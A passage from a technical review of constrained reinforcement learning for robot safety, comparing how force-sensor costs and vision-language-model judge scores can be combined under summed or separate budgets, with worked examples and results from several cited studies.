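A policy can learn only from violations that occur in training, and requiring both the judge's verdict and the sensor reading makes violations rarer. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Safety-ObjNav training in simple one-room scenes without the corners, clutter and hazardous objects of the full environment. The cost rose from 1.854 to 5.01 and success fell from 0.865 to 0.645. For the table-clearing arm, a cost for striking fragile objects would do little unless the practice tables had fragile objects within reach.

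These tests count violations of the same predicates the policy was trained on, and they don't measure force or damage. They also don't compare training on a conjunction with training on its parts, so a policy penalised for contact with any object, hazardous or not, might have done better or worse. The results are good evidence that a VLA can learn from this kind of cost, but they don't show that the conjunction works better than the other forms.

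#### How many multipliers?

The main text of *SafeVLA* writes the training objective with a separate multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each cost. The appendix, which describes the implementation, first adds the $K$ costs together:

$$c_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(s_t, a_t), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b)$$

This approach has one total cost $J_C$, one multiplier $\lambda$, one limit $b$ and one step size $\alpha$. As described, most predicates require several conditions to hold together, and training sums the predicates with every weight equal to 1. Colliding in a tight corner therefore adds as much to the total cost as touching a handsaw.

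### Letting the judge set the limit

A judge can contribute before any contact happens by estimating how much force each object can take:

$$c_t = \max\bigl(0,\ F_t - F_{\max}(o_t)\bigr)$$

Here $o_t$ is the object that the robot is touching. At the start of the table-clearing task, the judge might set limits of 20 N for the mug, 10 N for the laptop screen and 100 N for the sponge. The force sensor then checks those limits during the movement. This works with a slow judge, because the judge can take several seconds per object without delaying the sensor.

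An error in the judge's limit has no effect unless the robot touches the object. If the judge mistakes a glass vase for a plastic one, even an accurate sensor will enforce the wrong limit. One safeguard is to let the judge lower a standard limit but never raise it, so that $F_{\max} = \min(F_{\text{standard}}, F_{\text{judge}})$. The robot would then press on some sturdy objects more gently than it needs to.

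The glass above the laptop still has zero cost because the force is zero. To cover this case, the judge would have to limit a physical quantity other than force. Brunke and colleagues limit position, turning "not above the laptop" into a region that the gripper may not enter.

#### Which objects may the arm push aside?

*IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues) uses GPT-4o as a judge to decide which objects a robot arm may bump on its way to a target. An image-segmentation model outlines the objects, and GPT-4o receives the picture with each object numbered. It then scores each object from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, with higher scores for objects that tolerate contact less well. In one scene, it gave a toy bear 4 and a glass bottle 9.

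The program divides the space around the robot into small cubes and gives each cube the cost of the object that fills it. Empty space costs 0, the target costs −1, and the tabletop has a fixed cost of 10. The cost of a path is the sum over its waypoints:

$$\text{Cost}(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\tau|} C[\tau_i]$$

In simulation, the planner could accept paths with a total cost of up to 10. Two waypoints inside the toy bear would cost 8, which is within the limit, while two inside the glass bottle would cost 18. A single waypoint inside the bottle would cost 9 and also be within the limit, so the planner also keeps waypoints away from any object whose cost exceeds a set threshold.

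This is motion planning and not reinforcement learning, and there is no force sensor. The judge's number works as a price for entering an object's space, and the planner can't distinguish a light push from a hard one. The method is still the closest of these examples to a judge that sets contact limits, and its tests separate the effect of allowing contact from the effect of the judge's scores. In 20 simulated scenes, the arm succeeded at these rates:

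| Planner | Tries to avoid all contact | Contact allowed, every object costs 0 | Contact allowed, GPT-4o sets the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRT* | 37.75% | 42.75% | 63.25% |
| RRT | 34.75% | 45.50% | 58.75% |
| MPC | 20.75% | 39.50% | 41.00% |

(RRT and RRT* build a tree of possible movements from random samples, and RRT* also keeps looking for cheaper connections. MPC, or model predictive control, repeatedly plans a short way ahead.)

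With RRT*, allowing contact added 5 percentage points, and GPT-4o's costs added another 20.5. With MPC, nearly all the gain came from allowing contact. GPT-4o's costs seem to help only when the planner can use them well.

The arm succeeded if it reached the target with a low path cost, limited contact time and little movement of the most delicate objects, which a person had selected. The judge's scores set the path cost, so this measure of success isn't fully independent of the method. The average physical results hardly changed. With RRT*, delicate objects moved 6.08 cm under GPT-4o's costs and 6.32 cm when the planner tried to avoid all contact, and contact lasted 7.50 and 7.57 seconds, respectively. In a separate study, 27 people compared pairs of videos without knowing which method produced each one, and generally preferred the paths that used GPT-4o's costs.

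On a real Franka arm, Ling and colleagues' method succeeded in 63% of trials. LAPP, a planner that a person tells in words which objects it may touch, succeeded in 54% of trials with objects from its training images. The comparison with unfamiliar objects used only one scene, where Ling and colleagues' method succeeded in 70% of trials and LAPP in 50%.

The failures show how a sensor could have helped. In one trial the arm caught on a box. In another it knocked over a glass bottle, which hit the target tomato and sent it rolling away. The robot follows its planned path without reacting to what happens. With a force sensor and a force limit for each object, it could at least have stopped when it caught on the box.

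#### Stiffness and speed near people

A judge can also change how firmly a robot moves. *SafeHumanoid* (Mahmoud, Sam and colleagues, 2025) does this for the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid. A vision-language model receives images from the robot's head camera and fills in a fixed form, which includes the task, the main object, its fragility and whether a person is present. A search program compares the form with 16 stored scenarios and retrieves the stiffness, damping and speed settings of the closest one. The robot uses conservative default settings if no scenario matches well, if two match almost equally, or if it loses its connection to the computer that runs the model.

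The settings enter the formula that controls the torque at each joint:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{ref}} - q) + K_d\,(\dot q_{\text{ref}} - \dot q) + \tau_{\text{ff}}$$

The first term is the stiffness $K_p$ multiplied by the difference between the joint's target and actual angles. The second is the damping $K_d$ multiplied by the difference between its target and actual speeds, and $\tau_{\text{ff}}$ compensates for gravity. The stored values of $K_p$ run from 10 to 60. If these are in newton-metres per radian and a person's hand holds a joint 0.1 radians from its target, the stiffest setting pushes with about 20 N at a point 30 cm from the joint, and the softest with about 3 N.

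Low stiffness makes the force build up more slowly but doesn't cap it. If the target moves on while the hand stays trapped, the gap grows to 0.5 radians and the arm pushes with about 17 N even at the softest setting. A force limit would stop the arm at a fixed value, so a robot that works near people would be safer with both a force limit and low stiffness.

Mahmoud and colleagues report six tabletop experiments, including wiping a surface, picking up a cube and pouring from a soy sauce bottle. When a person's hand appeared during wiping or picking, the system reduced stiffness and speed and increased damping. It also chose a suitable setting for a pin, an object missing from the stored scenarios. An experiment counted as a success if the system made the right adjustment. All six succeeded, which shows that the model recognised the situations but not whether contact forces fell. Mahmoud and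 colleagues had used measured forces earlier to exclude scenarios with excessive force peaks from the stored set.

The system took up to 1.4 seconds to respond. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second covers 35 cm in that time, so if a hand suddenly enters the workspace, the arm could hit it before the softer settings arrive. Judge-set limits work best for properties that change slowly, such as the fragility of a mug. For a moving hand, the robot needs a safe setting in place before the judge responds.

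### Using measured outcomes to correct the judge

In the fifth form, the designer uses physical harm to correct the judge's scores instead of giving it a separate cost. After each table-clearing episode, a sensor or a person records whether anything broke or got wet. The designer uses these records to convert the judge's ratings into probabilities of harm, and the policy trains on those probabilities.

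The pipeline of Tayal and Nambi is a worked example, with obstacles in place of mugs and laptops:

1. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives each frame a set of ratings $V_k$, and their weighted sum is the severity score, $\rho = \sum_k w_k V_k$. In the navigation version, closeness to an obstacle and contact with it each have a weight of 5, heading towards it has 4, room to manoeuvre has 3 and being hidden from view has 2.
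2. Every frame receives the label of its whole episode, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. A logistic regression finds the $a$ and $b$ that best fit $P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(a\rho + b)$. The frame's safety margin is then $\hat\ell = -(a\rho + b)$, which is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones.
3. A second network, the safety critic, learns from these margins whether the robot can still stay safe after a given action.

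The critic estimates the worst margin ahead, assuming that the robot acts as safely as it can from the next step on:

$$Q(o,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\hat\ell(o) + \gamma \min\Bigl\{\hat\ell(o),\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q(o',a')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

Here $o$ is the current image, $o'$ is the next one, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. Suppose the current frame looks safe, with a margin of +4, but the arm is moving so fast that even its best continuation has a value of −1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic's value is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.95, so the action counts as unsafe.

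While the critic's value stays above a small threshold, training improves only the task reward. Below the threshold, it switches to only pushing the policy towards actions with a higher safety value. Tayal and Nambi tested this switch on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, by replacing it with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty that used the same critic. The share of episodes that reached the goal without a violation fell from 0.54 to 0.33. SafeVLA, their main baseline, scored 0.34, so the switch probably accounts for most of the improvement over it on this task.

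#### What can one label per episode teach?

Labelling whole episodes takes little work, but it doesn't show when the harm happened. If an episode has 100 frames and the robot bumps into something in one of them, all 100 count as unsafe in the fit. The regression also gives the safe and unsafe groups equal total weight, however common each one is. A fitted value of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean harm follows 70% of the time.

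The curve has only two adjustable numbers, and as long as $a$ is positive it can't change the order of the frames. If the judge rates a harmless frame as worse than a dangerous one, the calibrated judge does too. Calibration therefore can't fix the judge's poor ordering. In the simulated homes that SafeVLA uses, the judge's area under the ROC curve for single frames was 0.548, and guessing would give 0.5.

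The prompt's wording may have contributed. In these homes, the prompt states that the simulator has already detected a collision or safety violation and requests a severity rating. But the pipeline, as Tayal and Nambi describe it, scores every frame, including those in which nothing has happened, so the judge may well rate harmless frames too high. If the program instead called the judge only after a detected collision, the method would be closer to a conjunction, with the simulator detecting contact and the judge grading it.

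Calibration also misses any harm that the source of the labels can't detect. If only a contact sensor labels the table-clearing episodes, every dry pass over the laptop counts as safe, and the fit will tend to lower the cost of that route. Inspecting the laptop for water would fix the labels, but a probability still doesn't measure how serious the harm is. If one pass in 50 ends in a spill, the correct probability is 0.02, far below the 0.73 for knocking the mug. If the laptop is worth 1,000 and the mug 5, multiplying each probability by the loss reverses the order, with expected losses of 20 for the laptop and about 3.7 for the mug.

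#### Writing new questions from the judge's mistakes

A fitted curve can't correct frames ranked in the wrong order, so Tayal and Nambi also change the questions. They look for pairs of frames in which the unsafe frame received a safer score than the safe one. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives both images and the current questions, and proposes a new question that would have separated the two frames. The program adds the most frequently proposed questions.

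For the TurtleBot, 30 such pairs produced two new questions. One asks how close the robot is to the edge of an obstacle, and the other asks how far the obstacle overlaps the robot's own footprint in the image. Both come close to repeating the original questions about closeness and contact. Tayal and Nambi then measured how well the scores ranked 160 selected robot positions before contact:

| Judge | Five questions | Seven questions |
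|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.512 | 0.608 |

Extra questions helped the larger judge more than the smaller one, because the smaller judge often answered every question about a frame with the same rating. The larger judge's score of 0.608 still indicates a weak ranking, and 160 positions are too few to estimate it precisely.

The trained policies differed much less than the judges did. The TurtleBot succeeded in 56% of episodes with an average cost of 7.59 when trained with the smaller judge, and in 54% with an average cost of 6.90 when trained with the larger one. So a judge that ranked frames little better than chance led to almost the same policy. The critic may be averaging out the judge's errors over many frames, or the switch may matter more than the scores that feed it. Either way, the policy's success is weak evidence that the judge's individual scores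 were right.

#### Rubric scores against a plain collision signal

Tayal and Nambi also trained the same system with a binary signal from the simulator instead of the judge's scores. The signal was +1 for a safe step and −5 for a collision. Success again means reaching the goal with no violations.

| Simulated task | Binary: success | Rubric: success | Binary: cost | Rubric: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
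| TurtleBot navigation | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetch | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Franka arm reaching | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi write that the binary signal made task performance collapse on three of the four tasks. Their figures support this for the TurtleBot and the Franka arm. On Safety-CHORES navigation, the gap is 0.03, about as large as the variation between training runs of the same method. On the fetch task, the binary signal did better.

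The rubric achieved higher success than the binary signal on the TurtleBot and the Franka arm, but with more violations, at about 2.5 and 2.9 times the cost. Successful episodes have no cost by definition, so all of the cost comes from unsuccessful ones. On the TurtleBot, the average cost of an unsuccessful episode was about 15 with the rubric and 4 with the binary signal, so the rubric's failures were much worse. If each step of contact could break something, a designer might reasonably prefer the binary signal.

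The rubric's advantage over a binary signal may come from having a graded score at all, and not from the judge's understanding of the scene. Tayal and Nambi explain that the rubric score rises as the robot approaches an obstacle, while a binary signal gives no warning until a collision happens. A measured distance also changes gradually. In a simpler driving simulation, they gave the critic the exact distance to the nearest obstacle and reached a success rate of 0.38 with a cost of 1.13, compared with 0.32 and 1.30 for the rubric. On the TurtleBot and the Franka arm, the only hazard is an obstacle, so the judge has little to interpret.

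Tayal and Nambi compared the collision signal and the rubric only as alternatives. They could have tested the combination directly by giving the critic both, for example by using the rubric during the approach and the simulator's reading at contact.

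## What happens when the two costs are added under one budget?

Once each step has a measured cost and a semantic cost, a designer can put a single limit on their weighted total. If $J_P$ is the expected physical (measured) cost of an episode and $J_S$ is the expected semantic cost, the summed constraint is

$$w_P J_P + w_S J_S \le d$$

The weights set an exchange rate between physical damage and semantic violations. At the budget limit, a policy can add one unit of physical cost if it removes $w_P/w_S$ units of semantic cost, and it can make the same trade in reverse.

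Suppose the table-clearing arm's physical cost at each step is the number of newtons above the force limit, its semantic cost is a judge's score from 0 to 1, and both weights are 1. One step at 20 N over the limit then adds as much to the total as 20 steps that the judge scores 1. If the arm avoids one such press on the mug, it can hold the glass above the laptop for 20 more steps, or two seconds at ten actions a second, without changing the total. This exchange rate depends on the arbitrary choice of newtons as the unit. If the software recorded force in kilonewtons and kept the same weights, avoiding the press would offset only 0.02 of a step scored 1.

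*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls the weighted sum "fully compensatory" because an improvement in one criterion can make up for a deterioration in another. Training doesn't correct a badly chosen ratio between the weights $w_P$ and $w_S$. With one Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of physical cost is $\lambda w_P$ and the penalty per unit of semantic cost is $\lambda w_S$. When the arm hits the mug too often, $\lambda$ rises and both penalties increase by the same factor.

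Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, also adds costs together, as SafeVLA does. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that it returns a single cost per step, which in one task combines hazards, contact with vases and the vases' velocity.

### Where does a shared budget go?

The three invented routes introduced at the start show how much the result depends on the weights. The route past the mug has reward 1.00 and physical cost 0.6, the route over the laptop has reward 0.90 and semantic cost 0.5, and the route clear of both has reward 0.85 and no cost. Suppose the limit on the summed cost is 0.4 and $w_S$ stays at 1.

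Since the limit applies to the average, the best policy mixes the clear route with whichever risky route gives more extra reward per unit of summed cost. For the mug route, this ratio is $0.15/(0.6\,w_P)$, or $0.25/w_P$. For the laptop route, it is $0.05/0.5$, or 0.10. The two ratios are equal when $w_P$ is 2.5.

| $w_P$ | Past the mug | Over the laptop | Clear route | Average reward | Summed cost |
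|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 0.950 | 0.4 |
| 2.4 | 28% | 0% | 72% | 0.892 | 0.4 |
| 2.6 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.890 | 0.4 |

The arm uses the whole budget on one kind of harm. Raising $w_P$ from 2.4 to 2.6 takes it from never crossing the laptop to crossing it in four out of five episodes, while the reward hardly changes and the summed cost stays exactly at its limit. A real arm has many intermediate routes, so it would probably shift more gradually, but it would still be pushed toward one kind of harm.

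A weighted sum can also miss compromises. Suppose the two risky routes had the same reward, and a third route with that reward had 0.35 of each cost. Whatever the weights, one of the risky routes would have a lower total than the third. If only averages matter, missing the compromise does no harm, because alternating between the risky routes gives average costs of 0.30 and 0.25, both below 0.35. But someone who cares about the worst single episode might prefer the compromise.

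### Putting the costs on one scale

A sensible first step is to divide each cost by the amount the designer would tolerate in an episode:

$$\frac{J_P}{T_P} + \frac{J_S}{T_S} \le d$$

If the designer would tolerate two fully flagged steps and a total of 40 N of excess force across all steps, then $T_S$ is 2 and $T_P$ is 40. A step at 20 N over the limit uses half of the force allowance, and a fully flagged step uses half of the semantic allowance. One such force violation now offsets one flagged step instead of 20, and the choice of newtons or kilonewtons no longer matters.

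No single value of the budget $d$ enforces both tolerances. With $d = 1$, an arm that incurs exactly the tolerable amount of each cost fails because its total is 2. With $d = 2$, that arm passes, but so does an arm that never presses too hard and has four flagged steps, twice the tolerable number.

Normalising also doesn't settle how much each harm matters. *A bi-objective optimization framework for three-dimensional road alignment design* (2016) makes this explicit by splitting each weight into two factors:

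$$w_i = v_i N_i, \qquad N_i = \frac{1}{C_i^{\max} - C_i^{\min}}$$

The factor $N_i$ removes the unit by dividing by the range of cost $i$ among the best available trade-offs. $v_i$ is a preference that the user supplies, and the road study tried 51 values of it. For a robot, even $N_i$ is hard to obtain, because finding the best trade-offs requires training many policies.

Automatic rescaling also has problems. *The Weights can be Harmful* (2022), a study of optimisation in software engineering, discusses the formula $v/(1+v)$, which maps any positive cost $v$ to a value between 0 and 1 but can leave the larger cost dominant. For the arm, it turns 20 N into 0.95 and 60 N into 0.98, while a judge's full score of 1 becomes 0.5. The force cost still outweighs the judge's, and the difference between a moderate press and a hard one almost disappears. Another option is to divide each cost by its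 average so far in training, but then the relative weight of the two costs changes during training. As the arm learns to avoid the mug, the average physical cost falls and each remaining knock counts for more.

The costs can differ in shape as well as in units. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has some constraints with a cost of 0 or 1 and others whose cost grows as the robot moves deeper into a hazard region or further above a height limit. When a cost grows with depth, a weight that suits a shallow intrusion may be wrong for a deep one.

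### A collision cost and an image score on one multiplier

VLM-Safe-RL, which Tetteh and Fleming test in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, uses a simulator's collision cost and an image score to update the same multiplier. The image score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how closely an image matches a caption. For each rendered frame, the system averages CLIP's similarity scores for four descriptions of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and rescales the average to between 0 and 1. It does the same with four descriptions of safe driving. Training doesn't change CLIP, and the driving policy never receives the images.

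After each epoch of 20,000 steps, the program computes

$$g = (J_C - d) + \eta_2\,(\bar c - \tau)$$

and raises the multiplier if $g$ is positive or lowers it if $g$ is negative. Here $J_C$ is the average collision cost per episode, $\bar c$ is the average danger score per step, $\tau$ is a reference level for that score, and $\eta_2$ is its weight. Moving the constants to one side gives a summed constraint:

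$$J_C + \eta_2\,\bar c \;\le\; d + \eta_2\,\tau$$

The usual settings are $d = 25$, $\eta_2 = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.5$. On the race track, where each step of contact has a cost of 1, lowering the danger score from 1 to 0 in every frame would allow one extra step of contact per hundred episodes.

In VLM-Safe-RL, the sum affects only the multiplier. The penalty in the policy update is the multiplier times the collision cost, so a dangerous-looking frame adds nothing to that penalty. For the table-clearing arm, this makes VLM-Safe-RL a weaker combination than the summed constraint, under which holding the glass above the laptop would itself have a cost.

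#### How far does the image score move the budget?

The multiplier settles when $g$ is zero. Solving for the collision cost gives the effective budget:

$$J_C^* = d + \eta_2\,(\tau - \bar c)$$

On the hardest race-track level, the average danger score was 0.624, so

$$J_C^* = 25 + 0.01 \times (0.5 - 0.624) = 24.99876$$

The image score tightens a budget of 25 by about 0.0012. Because the score is always between 0 and 1, the shift cannot exceed 0.005 with these settings.

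A larger $\eta_2$ would move the budget further, but to tighten it by one unit the weight would have to be about 800 times as large. Even then it might do nothing that a smaller $d$ couldn't. In one set of 180 test episodes, the danger score had a mean of 0.6257 and a standard deviation of only 0.0065, so it was close to a constant. A score that rises in proportion to the collision cost has the same weakness. If $\bar c = a + bJ_C$, the multiplier settles at

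$$J_C^* = \frac{d + \eta_2(\tau - a)}{1 + \eta_2 b}$$

which is just another fixed limit on collisions. The semantic score has to vary independently of the collision cost to add anything, as it would for a glass above a laptop.

The nearly constant score also shows that costs in a sum need a common zero as well as a common unit. Suppose a designer added the danger score directly to the collision cost with a weight of 0.5. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a score of 0.6257 would add about 313 to the total, more than twelve times the budget, even if the car never touched anything. No policy could meet the budget, and the multiplier would keep rising. A judge that scores ordinary frames well above zero would cause the same problem, so the designer would first have to subtract the score of a safe frame.

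The training logs confirm that the image term had little effect. VLM-Safe-RL updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so the first step depends only on the sign of $g$. In two runs, the first-epoch costs were 45 and 150 over budget, yet both multipliers moved from 0.001 to 0.036. The image term could materially change the first step only by changing the sign of $g$.

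Tetteh and Fleming checked 8,572 epochs from 189 training runs. The image term was never larger than 0.0049, while the typical gap between cost and budget was 15.2, and it never reversed the sign of a nonzero gap. In four epochs the cost equalled the budget exactly, so the image term alone set the sign. When they replayed the updates without the image term, no multiplier changed by more than 0.00036.

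#### Crashes fell in one setting and rose in another

The main tests compared VLM-Safe-RL with PPO-Lagrangian, the same kind of constrained training without the image terms. MetaDrive is a driving simulator whose Easy, Medium and Hard settings have progressively more traffic and larger maps. In the Bullet task, a car must reach a goal while avoiding puddles and a moving box. A catastrophe is an episode whose cost exceeds 100, which is four times the budget.

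| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophes, VLM-Safe-RL | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

Medium and Bullet show no detectable change. The increase on Easy appeared in all three pairs of runs, but three runs per method are too few for an exact test to reach the usual 5% threshold. Its cause is unknown. On Hard, VLM-Safe-RL had fewer catastrophes in nine of ten matched pairs, but both methods far exceeded the budget of 25, with average test costs of 150 for PPO-Lagrangian and 105 for VLM-Safe-RL.

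The multiplier term can't explain the improvement on Hard, because removing it would have left the multiplier almost unchanged. That leaves the other use of CLIP, a reward bonus for frames that resemble the descriptions of safe driving. The bonus at each step is 0.1 times the safe-driving score, times a confidence gate:

$$\kappa = \bigl|\,2\sigma\bigl(s(m - c)\bigr) - 1\,\bigr|$$

The margin $m$ is the average similarity to the safe descriptions minus the average similarity to the dangerous ones. With the default settings, $s = 100$ and $c = 0$, a margin of 0.01 gives a gate of 0.46 and a margin of 0.046 gives 0.98. The gate is meant to reduce the bonus when CLIP doesn't clearly separate the two groups. But because of the absolute value, a frame that strongly resembled the dangerous descriptions would also produce a high gate value.

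In sampled videos from MetaDrive Hard, the gate's median value was between 0.90 and 0.98, so it let nearly all of the bonus through. The tests changed the bonus and the gate together, so they can't show which one helped on Hard, or why the same combination was followed by more crashes on Easy.

Some of the improvement may come from driving less. On Hard, 28.6% of VLM-Safe-RL's episodes had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Ordinary variation between runs is also large. When Tetteh and Fleming trained another five Hard policies with the same configuration, the catastrophe rate was 27.6% instead of 19.4%. That 8.2-point difference is not much smaller than the reported 12.2-point gain, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

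#### The image score didn't rise before a collision

An image score could still be useful if it warned of collisions before they happened. Tetteh and Fleming tested this on the race track with two trained policies, using 180 episodes for each. For every step without contact, they checked whether contact followed within the next 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps last 1.6 seconds). They tested whether the danger score, the safe-driving score, the margin and the gate were higher on the steps that were followed by contact.

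All 96 areas under the ROC curve were below 0.5, ranging from 0.149 to 0.497, so the scores tended to be lower before a collision. Counting the steps elapsed in the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614. Reversing the scores helped in some comparisons, but after Tetteh and Fleming adjusted for differences between episodes, neither policy's reversed gate reached 0.60, the test's preset threshold for evidence of warning.

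The gate looked better at recognising a collision already in progress. With $s$ and $c$ fitted to the test frames themselves, its area under the curve was 0.82 on one track level and 0.78 on another. Much of this came from the absolute value in the formula, which produced high gate values for contact frames because their margins tended to be unusually low. At a threshold of 0.2, the gate caught 99% and 87% of contact frames on the two levels, but most of its alarms were false.

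Even a perfect warning's timing would have had no effect on the multiplier, because the update averages scores over an epoch. The average is the same whether the high scores come before or after a collision.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), an earlier version of this work, reported that the image term anticipated danger and that catastrophes on MetaDrive Medium fell from 41% to 26%. The improvement on Medium disappeared in later tests, which used newly trained policies, more episodes per run, fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for each episode. The earlier version also reported that the method produced useful driving on the race track. In the later analysis, almost all of the logged return came from the CLIP bonus, and no policy completed any of the track's seven stages in 1,000 episodes.

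The earlier version also directly tested adding the image score to the collision cost. With one algorithm on the race track, the catastrophe rate was 20% with the added score and 13% without it. The later version omits this comparison and lists the image-cost weight as inactive in every reported run, so the result is weak evidence against adding the costs.

None of these experiments used a robot arm or measured force. CLIP only compares pictures with captions, while a reasoning judge could work out that a full glass is dangerous above a keyboard. Tetteh and Fleming replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about each frame, and found no detectable difference in collision cost across three runs. But the score had the same tiny weight in the multiplier, and the gate and query rate changed too, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of a better judge.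 Their results do show that adding a semantic score to a formula doesn't guarantee that the score affects training. A designer can check whether it does, with little compute, by replaying the multiplier updates without the score.

### When does a sum make sense?

A sum is easy to work with because it has one limit to set, one multiplier to track and one total to compare across policies, and the algorithm needs to learn only one prediction of future cost. *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) states that, with positive weights, the solution that minimises the sum is always Pareto optimal, so no other solution can lower one cost without raising another. It also warns that weights that looked reasonable beforehand may lead to an unacceptable solution, and the designer then has to solve the problem again, which for a robot means another training run. The race-track policies took about 20 hours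 each to train on one GPU, so trying 50 exchange rates at that speed would take roughly six weeks.

Trading one cost against the other can also be useful. If brushing the sponge lets the arm spend less time near the laptop, most owners would want the arm to brush it. Separate budgets could prevent this once the sponge budget had run out, even if plenty of the laptop budget remained.

Adding the two costs is easiest to justify when both are minor and share a natural unit, such as money. If $J_P$ is the expected cost of broken crockery and $J_S$ is the expected cost of water damage, their sum is the expected repair bill, and actual prices set the exchange rate. In the earlier example, the expected loss was about 3.7 for knocking the mug and 20 for passing over the laptop. The owner could then understand a limit of 5 per episode, though it would still allow the arm to cross the laptop in a quarter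 of episodes if nothing else went wrong.

Money is a poor unit for measuring an injured hand, because no number of undamaged mugs makes up for it. Adding the costs is therefore a bad way to handle that kind of harm, however carefully the designer sets the weights. Even when only crockery and laptops are at risk, logging $J_P$ and $J_S$ separately is useful while training on their total. In the three-route example, the designer could see immediately from the two values that the arm had switched from brushing the mug to carrying water over the laptop.

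## What changes when each cost has its own budget?

With separate budgets, each cost has its own limit and its own Lagrange multiplier, so the table-clearing arm can't make up for more time above the laptop by reducing contact with the mug. If the arm holds the glass above the laptop too often, only the penalty on the semantic cost rises. The designer no longer has to decide how many newtons are equivalent to a given judge score, but has to choose two limits, and training has to meet both at once.

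### Three policies

Suppose training can produce three policies. Policy A rarely touches anything but often carries the glass over the laptop. Policy B avoids the laptop but keeps knocking the mug. Policy C is slow and careful. The rewards and average costs per episode are invented.

| Policy | Reward | Measured cost | Semantic cost | Summed budget of 10 | Separate budgets of 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
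| A | 10 | 1 | 9 | Met | Semantic cost too high |
| B | 9.5 | 9 | 1 | Met | Measured cost too high |
| C | 8 | 3 | 3 | Met | Both met |

The summed budget selects A, which has the highest reward and a total cost of exactly 10. With separate budgets, only C meets both limits on its own, but the limits apply to averages, so the arm can also mix A and B. If it follows A in half of its episodes and B in the other half, both costs average 5, which meets both budgets. The average reward is 9.75, which is 1.75 higher than C's, and adding some of C to the mixture only lowers it. So even with separate budgets, the arm endangers the laptop in half of its episodes and the mug in the other half.

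Mixtures like this are normal in a CMDP. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy may have to choose at random between actions in order to meet several limits exactly. A learner that can't randomise will switch back and forth instead. *Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem* (2019) notes this problem for Q-learning, an algorithm that produces only deterministic policies. If both multipliers start at zero, the step size is 0.05 and the learner always takes the policy with the best score, training goes like this:

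| Update | Policy chosen | Multiplier on measured cost afterwards | Multiplier on semantic cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0 |

The cycle then repeats forever, and the learner never tries C because C never has the best score. The costs averaged over training are exactly on budget, but whichever policy the designer saves at the end has one cost at 9. The designer therefore has to test the saved policy itself rather than rely on averages from the training log.

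### Limits on single episodes

If neither A's costs nor B's vary between episodes, every episode of the mixture exceeds one of the two limits. A designer who wants to exclude this mixture can limit the costs of each episode, or the tail of the cost distribution, instead of the average. The table shows the best mixture under four versions of the limit, each applied to the two costs separately.

| Limit on each cost | A | B | C | Average reward |
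|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 9.75 |
| At most 10% of episodes above 5 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 8.35 |
| Worst 10% of episodes average at most 5 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 8.12 |
| Every episode at most 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.00 |

In the third row, A can make up at most a thirtieth of all episodes. The worst tenth of episodes by semantic cost is then one-third A, with a cost of 9, and two-thirds C, with a cost of 3, so the average is 5.

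Stricter limits don't help if the costs still share a budget. Every episode of A has a total cost of 10, so A would pass even if a summed limit of 10 applied to each episode. To get policy C, the designer needs limits that are both separate and strict.

A policy can often satisfy a strict limit while losing less reward if its input includes the cost incurred so far. The appendix of *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* illustrates this with a two-action problem. One action earns a point and continues the episode, the other ends it, and the total should be at most one point. If the limit applies to the average, one optimal policy continues with a probability of about one half at each step, so half of the episodes end with no points and a quarter end with two or more. A policy whose input includes the running total can continue once and then stop, earning exactly one point every time. Similarly,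 a robot arm that has already brushed a mug could take the longer way around it for the rest of the episode.

### Three budgets for a simulated car

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (UCP) gives the policy its remaining budget as an input and penalises the expected amount by which an episode exceeds the budget, instead of the average cost. In CarGoal1, a simulated driving task from Safety Gymnasium with one cost and a budget of 25, a version that limited the average had a mean cost of 24.4, but 36.4% of its episodes went over budget. Penalising the excess reduced that share to 9.4%, and the return fell only from 34.0 to 33.3.

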